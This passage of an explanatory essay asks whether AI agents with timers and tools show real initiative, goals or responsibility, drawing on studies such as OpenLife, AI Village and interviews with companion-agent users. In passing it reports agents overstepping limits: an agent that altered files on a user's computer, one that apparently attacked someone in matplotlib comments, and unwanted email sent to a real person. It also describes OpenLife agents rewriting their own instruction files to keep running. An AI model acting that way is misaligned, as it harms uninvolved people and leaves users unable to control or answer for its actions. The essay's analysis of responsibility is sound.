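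To test attribution, researchers have to vary what the observer knows. They could show people the same log of the visa check, tell only half of them that the prompt required a follow-up, and ask everyone what the assistant was trying to do. The paired requests suggested earlier would also help. If the assistant scheduled checks as often for someone who said they were merely curious as for someone planning a trip, it would be responding to the form of the question, and observers would be reading any concern for the trip into its behaviour.

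Szeider gives a small example of how much observers can differ. He had all six models rate the 18 finished runs for signs of conscious experience, on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9 for the same records. The raters were models asked to treat each record as their own, so people might respond differently.

### Is configured initiative real initiative?

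These behaviours may show real initiative even though someone built the timer, chose the tools and wrote the prompt. A human secretary also works within arrangements that other people made. The employer supplies the diary and the telephone, and the job description may include looking after the director's travel. If the secretary notices that a trip requires a visa, most people would still credit the secretary. The employer made the action possible, and even asked for that kind of help, but didn't think of the visa.

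Enabling conditions alone therefore can't settle whether the behaviour shows agency. How much they leave to be decided matters more. "Check this page every hour" leaves a secretary or an AI assistant little to decide, while "look after my travel" leaves a great deal.

The sceptic's better reply is that a secretary can hold an aim and revise it in different settings. A secretary might remember the visa on the train home, use another phone to reach the consulate when the office system fails, and drop the matter after learning that the director has a second passport. They might also tell the director that the job description is wrong. The visa assistant's aim, by contrast, lasts between calls only as stored text.

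People also write reminders and forget about them until an alarm rings, so relying on stored text can't be the whole difference between a person and the assistant. A person who reads an old reminder can weigh it against everything else they now know and want, whereas the assistant can weigh it only against what the harness supplies.

The OpenLife agents come closer to the secretary. They could rewrite the files that described who they were and how they should act, and later they could also change the interval between their wake-ups. But Masumori and colleagues found that a model that competently solves an assigned problem is much weaker at finding and solving problems that would help it keep running. No agent earned enough to cover its costs. The first income any of them earned independently was $5, for a book of essays sold on the 85th day.

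The comparison with a secretary shows that configuration doesn't rule out initiative. The visa assistant may still have less initiative than a secretary, because agents can hold and revise aims to different degrees. Researchers could measure how long an agent keeps an aim, and test whether it keeps the aim when its tools change and drops it when given a good reason.

### Goals, consciousness and moral responsibility

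An agent's behaviour is goal-directed if it adjusts its actions to reach an outcome. The visa assistant qualifies if it tries a second page when the first fails to load and stops once it has found a slot. Saying that it "wants" a slot can then be a convenient way to predict its actions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Feng and colleagues use it to explain how people can understand how a timer works and still speak of their agent's decisions.

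Owning a goal requires more than unprompted initiative. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) claims only that agents that set their own tasks appear to choose their goals. Under Masumori and colleagues' demanding standard for autonomy, an agent's norms must come from what it needs to continue existing. The visa assistant doesn't meet this standard, because a missed slot harms the user but makes no difference to the assistant.

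The AI Village agents are a less clear case. In October 2025, the organisers invited each agent to choose its own goal for the week (AI Digest, 2025). The agents' projects included generative art, news digests and bots for NASA pictures. They chose these subjects themselves, but did so because the organisers had told them to, and the organisers also decided when the period would end.

Neither kind of goal shows that an agent is conscious. A thermostat acts to keep a room warm, but few people think it is conscious. Szeider does not claim that his agents were conscious, and thinks their introspective writing most likely reflects training on human text. One of the companion builders said she knew that AI was not conscious, although her agent felt to her more like a conscious being.

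Moral responsibility usually depends on whether someone could understand what was at stake and act on that understanding. People who are responsible can also owe an explanation or compensation. An assistant can write an apology for a non-refundable booking, but it has no money to reimburse the user. None of these experiments tests whether a model meets the conditions for responsibility, so even strong evidence that a model tends to follow up unasked would not by itself shift the blame to the model.

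### Who answers for an action nobody ordered?

Even if nobody ordered an action, someone usually arranged the conditions for it. Where the responsibility lies depends partly on what had the final say, and Feng and colleagues found that this varied widely. Suppose the visa assistant sends a needless text at 3 a.m.:

- Sentient's code holds notifications during quiet hours. If one gets through, the developer's check has probably failed.
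- GAIA's prompt tells a background run started by mistake to stop without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. If it sends a text, the model has ignored its instructions, and the developer chose to rely on them.
- dylan-heartbeat, a component that adds wake-ups to a companion, sends whatever the model writes unless the model includes a marker for taking no action. The text may mean that the system is working as designed, and its designer is responsible for that default.

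The user sees the same text whether code enforces a behaviour, the model has only been told to follow it, or it happens by default, so Feng and colleagues want developers to show which is which. They also argue that users should always be able to inspect and correct both the agent's records about them and actions that affect other people. This proposal would help users trace a decision, but it doesn't settle who is legally liable for it.

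Users' share of the responsibility depends on what they knew and could control. Someone who never learned about the hourly visa check can hardly be held responsible for it. The operator of the matplotlib agent had told it to respond to comments without asking, so they accepted much of the risk, even if they never ordered an attack. An organisation can also accept such a risk. The unwanted email Rob Pike received had Claude Opus 4.5's name on it, but Willison called Sage's AI Village "the culprit".

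Calling an action the agent's own decision can hide these choices. Feng and colleagues point out that for some companion users, believing the agent makes its own decisions is part of what makes the relationship meaningful, which gives them a reason not to look further. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots focuses largely on ensuring users know they are talking to an AI. The people in the interviews already knew this but still saw their agents as independent.

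Knowing how the system worked didn't always lead them to set firm limits in advance, either. One participant didn't restrict her agent to reading files until it had changed some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. The woman who connected her agent to email chose not to read its letters, but they went to real people through an account she had set up. If a letter upset someone, she would be the one who could explain it, apologise and disconnect the account.
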